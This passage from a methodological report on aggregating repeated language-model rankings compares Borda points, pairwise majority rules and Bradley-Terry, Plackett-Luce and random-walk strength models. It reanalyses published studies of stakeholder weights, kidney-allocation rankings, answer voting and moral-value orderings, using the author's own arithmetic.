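| Running total to 3 | at least 2.18 | at most 1.44 | at most 1.42 | at least 2.12 |
| Running total to 4 | 3.18 | 2.12 | 1.99 | 3.12 |

In every row of the table, shareholders are ahead of customers in the base model and behind them after training. The reversal that Park reports therefore holds under every convex scheme, whatever the unpublished shares are. Shareholders also lost weight and customers gained it under all of these schemes. Only a scheme with larger gaps lower down the list could change these results.

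Park's other claim, that training left the imbalance almost unchanged, depends more on the points. When only first places count, the weights are the top-choice shares, and the imbalance is twice the total excess above 20%. Shareholders exceed 20% by 49 percentage points in the base model, so the imbalance is at least 0.98. The three unreported stakeholders share the remaining 23% of first places, and if one of them received all of it, the imbalance would be 1.04.

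After training, shareholders' share of first places exceeds 20% by 8 percentage points and customers' by 22, so the imbalance is at least 0.60. The other three share the remaining 30% of first places, and the imbalance reaches 0.80 if one of them has all of it. The imbalance therefore falls by 0.18 to 0.44, or roughly 18% to 42%, compared with 5% under Borda points (own arithmetic).

| | Base model | After training |
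|---|---|---|
| Imbalance, Borda points | 0.316 | 0.300 |
| Imbalance, first places only | 0.98 to 1.04 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Share of the maximum, Borda points | 79% | 75% |
| Share of the maximum, first places only | 61% to 65% | 38% to 50% |

The two schemes differ because the favourites before and after training have different patterns of ranks. In the base model, shareholders had an average rank of about 3.6 when they missed first place, while customers after training averaged about 2.5 when they missed it (own arithmetic). Customers won less often but usually stayed near the top, and the Borda count gives the two patterns nearly equal scores.

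Part of the gap between the two schemes may come from how they combine the eight decisions. The first-place shares are pooled, while Park's Borda figures seem to be averages of eight separate imbalances. Opposite preferences in different decisions cancel out only in pooled figures, so the trained model could be just as one-sided as before in each decision. The rescoring supports a claim about the model's overall leaning across the eight decisions, but it does not show whether the model became less one-sided in a typical decision.

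The favourite's weight doesn't have this problem, because both of its figures are pooled. Under the Borda count, it barely changed, from 0.279 for shareholders before training to 0.275 for customers afterwards. When only first places are counted, it fell from 0.69 to 0.42.

The shares are also rounded to whole percentages, which could widen the base model's range to 0.97–1.05 and lower the bottom of the other range to 0.58. If the 400 runs are independent, random variation between them adds a standard error of about 0.05 to the base model's lower limit (own arithmetic). Neither effect is large enough to explain a fall of 0.18, although eight decisions are a small sample to generalise from.

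Which of the two results matters more depends on whether an organisation will act on the model's first choice or its whole ranking. Anyone with all 800 rankings could calculate how the imbalance changes under any other scheme, for each decision separately.

### A shift that changed sign

Changing the points can also reverse a finding about fairness, as it did in a study of organ allocation. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records of kidney donors and patients from the United States transplant network. They asked three models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro) to rank 15 candidates for each of 20 kidneys. All the candidates matched the kidney in blood type, height and weight. For each kidney, the candidates were listed in three random orders, and each model answered five times per order, which gave 300 rankings per model.

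Each model did this twice, once with all the information about the candidates and once without their blood type, height and weight. The
second prompt still included details such as ethnicity, gender, place of residence and time on the waiting list. For each group of patients, Murray and colleagues subtracted the average Borda score with all the information from the average score without the medical details. A positive result means the group ranked higher when the medical details were missing.

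They then repeated the analysis with more weight on the top places. They multiplied each zero-based Borda score by the logarithmic discount, so the candidate at rank k receives (15 − k)/log₂(k + 1) points. The first three places receive 14, 8.2 and 6 points. Moving from second to first gains 5.8 points, compared with only 0.26 for moving from last to second-to-last (own arithmetic). The paper lists 1.09 and 0.87 points for the 13th and 14th places, but the formula gives 0.53 and 0.26, so either the list or the formula appears to be wrong.

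Removing the medical details appeared to hurt Hispanic candidates when ranks were scored with Borda points, but to help them when ranks were scored with logarithmic points. Murray and colleagues trace this result to Gemini. Without the medical details, Gemini moved Hispanic candidates down as a group, but mostly in the middle and lower ranks, where logarithmic points hardly differ from one rank to the next.

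Under any scheme, the shift is the sum of the changes in the group's top-k shares, each multiplied by the gap in points between place k and the next. If all the changes had the same sign, no scheme could reverse the sign of the total. The two totals have opposite signs, so removing the medical details must have put more Hispanic candidates among the first k for some values of k and fewer for others. Unlike the two totals, a table of those 14 changes would show where in the ranking each effect occurred.

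The paper's text conflicts with its table of averages on the direction of Gemini's shifts. According to the text, Hispanic candidates rank lower when the medical details are missing, but in the table Gemini's average Borda score for them rises from 7.34 with all the information to 8.09 without the medical details. The text also describes women and Asian candidates as ranking higher without the medical details in all three models, but in the table Gemini's averages fall from 7.64 to 6.99 for women and from 8.25 to 5.96 for Asian candidates.

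The most likely explanation is that the labels of Gemini's two conditions are swapped in the table. Swapping them back would resolve all three conflicts. It would also fit the statement that all the models ranked more consistently without the medical details, since the table now shows larger standard deviations for Gemini in that condition.

The results of the separate task of choosing a single candidate fit the same pattern. Without the medical details, Claude chose a white candidate 49 times out of 300 and GPT-4o 54 times. With all the information, they did so 121 and 120 times. For Gemini, the table lists 142 times without the details and 81 with them. Murray and colleagues report this as an opposite trend, but it could be another effect of the same labelling error.

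Swapped labels would not explain why the sign differs between the two schemes, because exchanging the conditions reverses the shift under both. It is still unclear whether Gemini treated Hispanic candidates better or worse under each scheme. Only 60 of the 300 candidates were Hispanic, so a few of them could account for much of the shift.

The right points for this task depend on how hospitals use the ranking. If a single kidney goes to the first person who accepts it, the top few places matter most, which is a reason to use the logarithmic points. Murray and colleagues argue that a small difference in the middle of the list can also lengthen a patient's wait, which is a reason to use points that distinguish the middle ranks.

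### A case where the points hardly mattered

Changing the points made little difference in Usman and colleagues' work on questions about images. Besides the confidence ranking described earlier, they ranked a model's sampled answers by a score that combines confidence with how much of the model's attention went to the image. They again used one-based Borda points raised to a power as votes, and tried four powers. The table shows the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, averaged over three question sets and three sample sizes.

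| Votes per answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 54.51% |
| Borda points to the power 0.3 | 54.97% |
| Borda points to the power 0.7 | 55.21% |
| Borda points to the power 1.2 | 55.19% |
| Borda points to the power 2.0 | 54.93% |
| Zero-based Borda points | 55.23% |

Accuracy is between 54.9% and 55.2% for all four powers. When Usman and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence alone, accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points across the same four powers in each of three models. A researcher could pick any of these schemes without losing much accuracy.

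Average accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change. Usman and colleagues compare zero-based Borda votes with equal votes for a larger model, InternVL3-8B, using 32 sampled answers per question. The Borda votes corrected 110 answers that equal votes had got wrong, and got 53 wrong that equal votes had got right. At least 163 of the 4,230 questions therefore had a different outcome, but the net gain was only 57 (own arithmetic). Similar changes might be hidden in the flat averages for the four powers. In a study of stakeholders, the weights of individual items are the finding, so changes cannot cancel out in this way.

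One of their examples shows how a crossing affects a single question. Asked how much of a picture two people on a bench occupied, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "more than 50%" in 16 of 32 samples, "less than 30%" in 15, and something else in one. The correct answer, "less than 30%", lost under equal votes but won under zero-based Borda votes because more of its support came from highly ranked samples.

An answer in this task can occupy many places in the same ranking, so the points for last place can affect the order. Unlike zero-based points, one-based points add one vote for every sample that supports an answer, which favours the more common answer. The choice can't affect the order when the model ranks each stakeholder exactly once.

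### When the choice matters

Changing the points can reverse the order of two items only if their top-k shares cross as k increases. This tends to happen when one item ranks first in many runs and near the bottom in the rest, while the other item is nearly always second or third, like A and B in the twenty-run example. Top-heavy points help the first item, and points that fall slowly at the top help the second.

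Two items with equal mean ranks always cross unless their top-k shares are identical for every k. Their shares have the same sum over all k, so an item with a higher share at one k must have a lower share at another. Readers can therefore infer little from a tie in Borda weights about how the two items would compare under other points, and the same caution applies to near-ties.

The order of two items can also depend on the points when their Borda weights are far apart. Suppose that, of five items, A comes first in 20% of runs and last in the other 80%, while B comes second in every run. Their mean ranks are 4.2 and 2.0, so B has more than twice A's one-based Borda weight. But if only first places earn points, A ranks above B, because B never comes first (own arithmetic).

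Claims about imbalance need a separate check, because the dominance test concerns only the order of two scores. For five items, rescoring both models with the top-1, top-2, top-3 and top-4 schemes is a good start, but it doesn't cover every mixture of those schemes. A researcher can use a computer to try mixtures directly, calculate both models' imbalances for each one, and report how often the first model is more one-sided. Varying the shares of the four schemes in steps of 10% gives 286 combinations (own arithmetic). Points for last place can stay at zero in this check, since raising them shrinks both imbalances by the same factor.

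## Comparing Borda with other aggregation rules

Every points scheme uses only how often an item lands in each place. Two other groups of rules are common in work on language models. One compares items in pairs by counting which ranks higher in more runs. The other estimates hidden strengths for the items, treating the runs as noisy evidence of them. Results from both can differ from the Borda count in ways that no change of points would reveal.

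### Counting majorities

Complete rankings give a result for every pair of items. The table shows how many of the twenty runs rank the row item above the column item (own arithmetic).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 11 | – | 15 | 20 |
| C | 11 | 5 | – | 20 |
| D | 11 | 0 | 0 | – |

A has the most first places but loses to every other item by 11 to 9, because the eleven runs that don't rank A first all rank it last. B beats every other item. This section calls A the pairwise loser and B the pairwise winner, known in voting theory as the Condorcet loser and the Condorcet winner.

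The Copeland rule ranks each item by how many others it beats. B beats three, C two, D one and A none, so the order is B-C-D-A. Dividing these scores by their total of six would produce numbers that look like weights but measure strength of preference poorly, because D's 11–9 win over A counts as much as C's 20–0 win over D.

For each possible order of the items, the Kemeny-Young rule counts a disagreement every time a run ranks two items the other way round, and it picks the order with the fewest disagreements. In the twenty-run example, B-C-D-A has 32 disagreements out of 120 pair results, the Borda order B-C-A-D has 34, and A-B-C-D has 38 (own calculation). The rule yields an order but no weights. A computer can check all 120 orders of five items instantly, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the list.

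Majorities can also form a cycle. If a model answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B once each, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one. Copeland and Kemeny-Young both leave the three items tied. When the majorities in a three-item cycle differ in size, Kemeny-Young overrides the narrowest one.

Pairwise rules can be very sensitive to a few runs. If two of the B-C-D-A runs had been A-B-C-D, A would beat every other item by 11 to 9, and both rules would move it from last to first, while the Borda order would stay the same. A would beat every other item in about a quarter of bootstrap resamples of the twenty runs (own arithmetic). Any report of a pairwise order should therefore give the size of each majority.

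We can calculate part of the pairwise result from Park's published figures. Shareholders came first in 69% of the base model's rankings, so over the eight decisions combined they beat every other stakeholder in at least 69% of runs. After further training, customers had a mean rank of 1.88, so on average 0.88 stakeholders ranked above them. Customers' loss rates against the other four stakeholders must add up to 0.88, so at most one of those rates can reach 50%. Customers therefore beat at least three of the four, but the figures don't show whether they beat all four.

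### Estimating strengths

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength. If the strengths of two items are p and q, the first beats the second with probability p/(p + q). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Dividing the strengths by their total gives a weight vector. An item with twice the weight of another should beat it two times out of three.

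When every pair meets equally often, as in complete rankings, Bradley-Terry always puts the items in Borda order. The fitted strengths must reproduce each item's total wins, which equal its zero-based Borda points. Expected wins rise with strength, so an item with more wins gets a higher strength. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the single Bradley-Terry model behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, as effectively equivalent to Borda scores. If a study reports both orders from the same complete rankings, their agreement adds no evidence for its finding.

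The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings. It draws the first-place item with probability proportional to its strength, then fills each later place the same way from the items left. If the strengths add up to one, each item's strength is the probability that it comes first.

Spectral methods get their weights from a random walk between items. In Rank Centrality, a common spectral method, the walk picks another item at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of runs in which that item ranks above the current one. Otherwise it stays where it is. An item's weight is the long-run share of time the walk spends on it. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, these weights equal the model's strengths.

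The next table applies the methods to the twenty-run example (own arithmetic).

| | Rivals beaten (Copeland) | One-based Borda | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.235 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| B | 3 | 0.330 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.280 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| D | 1 | 0.155 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The four sets of weights put the items in the same order, with A narrowly ahead of D under Plackett-Luce. Plackett-Luce gives A a strength of 0.08, which implies that A comes first in 8% of runs, but A came first in 45%. It also gives the most frequent ranking, A-B-C-D, a probability of only about 4%. Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats D in 73% of runs, but A did so in 45% (own arithmetic).

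These gaps show that neither model fits. In Plackett-Luce, an item strong enough to come first in 45% of runs would rarely come last, but A came last in 11 of 20 runs. A's fitted strength is low, which explains its last places but not its first places. Researchers who publish fitted strengths should therefore publish the predicted and observed first-place shares alongside them.

Small changes to a spectral method can matter just as much. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) treat Borda scores, Bradley-Terry strengths and Rank Centrality as different quantities that a researcher could estimate from the same preference probabilities. Their formula for Rank Centrality makes the walk leave its current item at every step. Applied to the twenty runs, it gives A 0.32, B 0.31, C 0.26 and D 0.11 (own arithmetic), so A moves from third to first.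 A strong item such as B scores higher when the walk is allowed to stay, because the walk then rarely leaves it.

### The same model on two scales

Borda weights and Plackett-Luce strengths differ greatly even when Plackett-Luce is exactly right. Suppose a model produces its rankings from strengths of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The first item beats the other four with probabilities 0.50/0.70, 0.50/0.65, 0.50/0.60 and 0.50/0.55, which add up to 3.23. It therefore earns 4.23 one-based points on average, which gives it a weight of 0.28, compared with its strength of 0.50. The table shows the results for all five items (own arithmetic).

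| Item | Strength | Expected one-based Borda weight | Expected zero-based Borda weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The strongest item has ten times the strength of the weakest but only 2.3 times its one-based Borda weight. Both measures correctly describe the same behaviour. The strongest item's strength of 0.50 means that it comes first in half of all runs, while its Borda weight of 0.28 means that its mean rank is 1.77. It would be a serious mistake to read 0.28 as the probability of the model choosing that item, or to compare it with a Plackett-Luce strength from another study.

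### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet devised an example in which every points scheme agrees and the pairwise result still differs. His 81 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A-B-C | 30 |
| A-C-B | 1 |
| B-A-C | 29 |
| B-C-A | 10 |
| C-A-B | 10 |
| C-B-A | 1 |

B is ranked first on 39 ballots and A on 31, and each is in the top two on 70. B therefore passes the top-k test against A. It scores higher than A under any scheme that gives more points for first place than for second, and ties with A if both places get the same number. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, B scores 109, A 101 and C 33. But A is the pairwise winner, beating B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21 (own arithmetic).

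A study can therefore pass the dominance test and still have readers who reject its order, because passing shows only that the choice of points scheme doesn't affect the order. In Condorcet's example, a majority of one vote separates A and B, so a researcher with 81 runs would have no basis for calling either the favourite. But the conflict would remain if every group of voters were a hundred times as large.

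### Changing the list of items

Deleting D from the twenty-run example leaves nine runs of A-B-C, six of B-C-A and five of C-B-A. With points of 2, 1 and 0, B gets 26, A 18 and C 16. With D on the list, C was ahead of A by 36 to 27. Removing the least popular item has therefore reversed the order of A and C, although each run still ranks those two in the same order as before (own arithmetic).

Deleting D takes 20 points from C but only 9 from A, because D ranked below C in all twenty runs and below A in only nine. Adding a similar but weaker option has the opposite effect. For example, adding "suppliers" to a list of stakeholders would raise the Borda standing of those the model regularly ranks just above suppliers.

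Pairwise majorities between the remaining items don't change, so C still beats A by 11 to 9. The Copeland and Kemeny-Young orders of B, C and A also stay the same here, though they too can depend on which items are present when the majorities form a cycle.

Plackett-Luce assumes that the ratio between two items' strengths does not depend on the other items in the list, so removing an item and refitting is a useful check on the model. With D on the list, A's fitted strength is about 0.28 times C's. Without D, the fitted strengths are 0.23 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.25 for C, so the ratio is 0.92 (own arithmetic). If the model fitted the data, the two ratios would differ only by sampling error.

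Near-duplicates cause similar trouble for ratings based on the Bradley-Terry formula, including Elo, which was designed for chess. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Once there are ten identical Bs, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time, because the many close contests with the Bs outweigh the one lopsided contest between A and C. Some pairwise rules, such as ranked pairs and the Schulze method, resist this kind of duplication.

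All these calculations assume that the model would keep the remaining items in the same order if the prompt didn't mention D. A shorter list might change that order, so a researcher who doubts whether an item belongs should collect some runs without it.

### The case for the Borda count

In 1974 H. Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four conditions:

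1. It treats all items alike.
2. Given a single ranking, it picks the item at the top.
3. If every pair of items is tied, it declares all the items tied.
4. If two separate sets of rankings have one or more winners in common, the combined set has exactly those winners.

Most sensible rules meet the first two conditions. The third rules out other points schemes. Suppose one run ranks the options A-B-C-D and another ranks them D-C-B-A, so each option beats every other option once and loses to it once. The Borda count gives all four the same score, but harmonic points give A and D 1.25 each and B and C only 0.83 (own arithmetic). Lanctot and colleagues call the fourth condition population consistency and note that no deterministic rule can satisfy it and also always pick the pairwise winner.

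The fourth condition is appealing in practice for repeated runs. If a model ranks customers first in both the morning and afternoon batches, it would be odd for employees to come first in the combined data.

Another argument for the Borda count is that it is the only positional rule that never ranks a pairwise loser first. A pairwise loser loses to every other item by a majority, so it wins less than half of all its comparisons and its Borda score is below average. By the same reasoning, a pairwise winner always scores above average and can't come last. Counting first places puts the pairwise loser on top in the twenty-run example. The Borda count's guarantee covers only first place, however, and it still ranks A above D in that example, although D beats A.

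Donald Saari argues for the Borda count on the grounds that certain groups of rankings are balanced and should cancel out. A ranking and its reverse form one such group. Another is a full rotation, such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, in which each candidate takes each place once. Adding or removing such groups never changes the Borda order. With three candidates, adding a ranking and its reverse can change the order under every other points scheme, and adding a rotation can change it under pairwise rules such as Copeland and Kemeny-Young.

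Condorcet's 81 ballots include ten each of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and one each of A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. Removing these 33 ballots leaves 48 voters, who all rank C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20 (own arithmetic). In Saari's view, B is the rightful winner, and A's one-vote majority over B comes from ballots that should have had no effect.

The same split shows that Copeland and Kemeny-Young, which are pairwise rules, violate Young's fourth condition. Among the 33 rotating ballots, the three candidates beat one another in a cycle, each by 21 to 12, so both rules produce a three-way tie. Among the other 48 ballots, B wins. B is the only winner common to both sets, but A wins under both rules when the sets are combined (own arithmetic).

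### The case for pairwise majorities

Defenders of Condorcet's method can reply that the 33 ballots do contain information about A and B, since 21 rank A above B and 12 rank B above A. Treating them as a tie discards a clear majority on the question at issue, only because of where those voters placed C.

The disagreement is about whether the distance between two items in a ranking is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. On the ten B-C-A ballots, B is two places above A, while on the A-B-C and C-A-B ballots, A is one place above B. The Borda count treats the bigger gap as a stronger preference. This is reasonable if the items are spread fairly evenly, so that an item in between usually indicates a real difference. It is less reasonable when the list is an arbitrary selection, because a researcher can widen the gap by adding an item that the model places between the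 other two.

Kemeny-Young also does better on consistency than Young's theorem suggests. If two batches of runs have the same complete Kemeny-Young order, the combined runs have that order too, because it has the fewest disagreements with the rankings in each batch. Combining batches that share a winner can change the winner only when the rest of their orders differ. A researcher who reports whole orders may find this acceptable.

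Condorcet's view of an election as a way to pool imperfect judgements also supports a pairwise rule. In 1988 Young showed that if every pairwise judgement is correct with the same probability, greater than one half, the Kemeny-Young order is the most likely true order. He also showed that when that probability is only slightly above one half, the Borda winner is the item most likely to be best. Both results assume that a true order exists. This assumption makes sense for ranking six models by their ability to solve maths problems, but it is much less clearly justified for ranking stakeholders, where a model's rankings may vary between runs because it has no fixed order.

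Gölz and colleagues give a different reason to prefer a pairwise method when many people with different tastes compare options. They measure how far a rule can fall short of the highest possible average benefit to users. In their model, people are more likely to choose the option that benefits them more, and β sets how sharply their choices respond to the difference. When β is large, the best possible average can be about β/2 times what a pairwise method called maximal lotteries achieves, and no rule in a broad class can guarantee a smaller ratio. The Borda count's worst-case ratio is at least about β, which is twice as large.

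A maximal lottery assigns each item a probability of being chosen, such that no other set of probabilities beats it by a majority on average. Used as weights, these probabilities describe priorities poorly, because a pairwise winner gets a probability of 1 and every other item gets zero. In the twenty-run example, B gets the probability of 1.

For a study that needs weights, these arguments favour Borda as the main figure, because Copeland and Kemeny-Young don't yield meaningful ones. The pairwise table belongs beside it, since it has only ten independent entries for five items and lets readers calculate the Borda, Copeland, Kemeny-Young and Bradley-Terry results. However, the table and all four rules can fail to show how polarised a population is. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues construct a population split 60 to 40 between two opposite rankings and a much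 less polarised population with exactly the same pairwise results.

### Comparisons on data from language models

Most comparisons of aggregation rules in this field rank models by the quality of their answers. In the largest, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) had 20 models attempt four sets of 30 olympiad-style maths problems, 80 times per problem, and ranked the models by 72 methods. Kendall's tau between each method's order and the order by overall accuracy averaged 0.93 to 0.95 across the four sets, and on each set between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the accuracy order exactly. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.95 means that about five pairs are reversed, ignoring ties (own arithmetic).

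Some of this agreement follows from the type of data. Each attempt is either right or wrong, so it sorts the models into two groups. With averaged ties, the gap in Borda points between the groups is half the number of models, however many are in each group. Summed over attempts, Borda points therefore rank the models by accuracy. Pairwise margins also follow accuracy, because one model's wins over another minus its losses equal the difference in their numbers of correct answers, so cycles can't occur (own derivation). This probably explains why 21 methods, including several voting rules, gave identical results on the hardest set when Hariri and colleagues used one attempt per problem.

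The lowest values of tau, between 0.68 and 0.79, came from methods that weight problems by difficulty and from a few voting rules, including minimax. Minimax ranks each item by its heaviest defeat, which can give strange results. In the twenty-run example, A's heaviest defeat is 9–11, C's is 5–15 and D's is 0–20, so minimax puts A second even though A loses to every other item (own arithmetic).

Full rankings can in principle produce more disagreement between aggregation methods. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses full rankings to compare versions of a Llama model trained on ratings from different groups of people with the untrained model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the five models' answers to 3,000 questions, five times per question. All six aggregation methods reported in the study put the models in the same order. The table shows weights for three of the methods,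 calculated for this report from the published scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Model version | One-based Borda | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel matching the US population | 0.231 | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Existing US-representative subset | 0.208 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.205 |
| All raters, unweighted | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.196 |
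| No preference training | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.107 |

The best model has 1.4 times the weight of the worst under Borda and 2.6 times under Plackett-Luce, from the same 15,000 rankings.

The six methods provide fewer than six independent checks on the ranking. The study's "Copeland score" is the number of individual comparisons won minus the number lost. Apart from rounding, this equals 15,000 × (2 × average Borda points − 4), so it must give the same order as Borda (own arithmetic). A true Copeland score would count the rivals that each model beats by a majority. The fifth method, a Mallows model, assumes that a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it reverses relative to a central order, and its best-fitting central order is by definition the Kemeny-Young order. Bradley-Terry used the majority result for each question, and its order also follows from total wins. The agreement between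 Borda, Kemeny-Young and Plackett-Luce is more useful evidence. With the smallest models, whose scores were closer together, Kemeny-Young returned the same order in 94% of bootstrap resamples.

Gao and colleagues tested eight aggregation rules against human opinion. Six models ranked one another's answers to each question, and each rule combined the six rankings into one. The researchers then compared each combined ranking with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes. The table gives the average correlation per question for four of the rules on a set of general questions.

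| Rule | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average rank | 0.300 | 0.322 |

The results on these questions only weakly support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that Kemeny-Young is the most effective rule. Copeland does better than Borda on one measure and worse on the other, and the Dodgson rule has the highest average tau, 0.370. The correlations also vary a lot between questions, with standard deviations of about 0.33 to 0.54 for these rules.

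With complete rankings, average rank and the Borda count (the last two rows) must produce the same order, so the gap of 0.026 in their average tau can come only from details such as the treatment of ties. Kemeny-Young's lead over Borda on that measure is smaller, at 0.014, so it may also come from such details. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, had a negative average correlation on both measures. That is strange because it uses the same rankings as the other rules, and someone might have read its output in the wrong direction.

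### When the items are the model's own priorities

In all three comparisons, the items are models, and accuracy or human votes can serve as an outside standard. When the items are stakeholders or values and each vote is another run of the same model, there is no correct order for a rule to recover. So a high correlation with Chatbot Arena is no reason to think that Kemeny-Young describes a model's priorities better than Borda does. Researchers have to choose a rule based on what they want the weights to mean.

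*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) weights moral principles by Plackett-Luce strengths instead of average ranks. The researchers gave four language models 472 moral scenarios in Chinese, each with two options that stood for different principles. Each model picked an option and rated its certainty from 1 to 3, then repeated the task with the options swapped. The researchers turned these choices into a weight for each principle using a spectral method, which repeats a random-walk calculation until it reaches the best-fitting strengths. If the Plackett-Luce model fits, a principle with twice the weight of another should be chosen over it in two out of three direct conflicts.

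Weights of this kind suit studies in which the model chooses between two options and never produces a full ranking. They usually look more unequal than Borda weights, so comparing them with Park's stakeholder weights can't show that models are more one-sided about morality than about business.

### Borda scores in preference training

The Borda count also appears in training, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* examines DPO when the training data pools choices from people with different tastes. With unlimited data, ranking responses by how much DPO raises their probability relative to the original model gives the same order as ranking them by their Borda scores against alternatives drawn from the training data.

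The result depends on the list of alternatives, as it did when D was removed from the twenty-run example. In the paper's illustration, two equally common types of user rate three responses. One type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average, 5. DPO favours the second response when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but switches to the first when the third makes up 4%, although the ratings are the same.

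## What the weights say about the model's preferences

### Three ways to get equal weights

At least three kinds of behaviour produce equal Borda weights, so equal weights don't by themselves show that a model is even-handed. The model may rank the items at random. It may give one ranking in half its runs and the exact reverse in the other half. Or its answers may form a cycle, with A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A, C-D-A-B and D-A-B-C equally common. In each case every mean rank is 2.5, every weight is 0.25, and Kendall's W is zero apart from sampling noise. The table shows where the three differ (own arithmetic).

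| Behaviour | First places | Pairwise results | Different rankings in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% each | All 50–50 | About 22 |
| Two opposed rankings | A 50%, D 50% | All 50–50 | 2 |
| Cycle | 25% each | A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, each 75–25; other pairs 50–50 | 4 |

Random answers produce the same place counts as the cycle and the same pairwise table as the opposed rankings. Checking both the counts and the table can still miss a pattern. If the model also gives the reverse of each ranking in the cycle, all eight equally often, each item appears equally often in every place and wins half its comparisons with every other item. Random answers would give the same result, but they would use all 24 possible orders.

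The safest check is to list the rankings with their frequencies. Fifty random rankings of five items would contain about 41 different orders (own arithmetic), so finding only a handful is strong evidence against indifference. This holds only if the researcher shuffled the items, since an indifferent model might repeat the order in the prompt.

Park's further-trained model needs this kind of check because shareholders have a weight of 0.199, almost exactly an equal share, yet came first in 28% of runs. An indifferent model would put them first in 20%, a difference of four standard errors if the 400 runs are independent. When shareholders didn't come first, their mean rank was about 3.8, worse than the 3.5 that an even spread over the other places would give. They must have come fourth or last in at least 28% of all runs (own arithmetic).

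The model might put shareholders first in about 28% of the runs for every decision, or it might put them first in nearly every run for two decisions and in hardly any for the other six. An organisation could learn to anticipate the second pattern, but not the first. The frequencies for each decision would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

Park treats the weights as shares of attention or resources that the model allocates to the stakeholders, but the model might divide a real budget quite differently if asked to.

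### Testing for an underlying order

Borda weights always put the items in some order, because numbers can always be sorted. Researchers need a test that the model's judgements could fail to find out whether the judgements themselves have an order.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They showed five models two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and asked which was morally worse. One might describe a driver swerving to hit a squirrel, and the other a coach's wife raising money for his rivals.

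Seven principles form 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 choice sets for each of the five models, or 60 in all. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling.

They then compared each choice set with three standards:

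- **One order, weakly followed.** A single order exists, and in every pair the model favours the higher principle with a probability of at least 50%.
- **One order, firmly followed.** The same, but with a probability of at least 90%.
- **A mixture of orders.** The model behaves as if it drew one of several orders each time. If it puts X above Y with a probability of 90%, and Y above Z with a probability of 90%, then both must hold in at least 80% of draws. It must therefore put X above Z at least 80% of the time.

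The table shows how many choice sets met each standard.

| Model | One order, weakly | One order, firmly | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The models' judgements were much more consistent than random choices would be, but most models followed a single order only loosely. If the direction of each pair were random, only 0.24% of choice sets would fit a single order. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed the weak standard, the published results list only one cycle of three principles, and reversing one of the 21 pairs would restore an order (this report's count).

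The order of presentation is a bigger problem. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two descriptions in each pair, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity gave a different ranking or a different set of violations. In Grok's fourth set, the swap reversed the preference in 18 of the 21 pairs (own arithmetic), which means the model picked the same numbered option both times. Passing the test under one order is therefore weak evidence of a moral ranking. A model that always picked the first option would pass without a violation if the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence.

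### What averaging can hide

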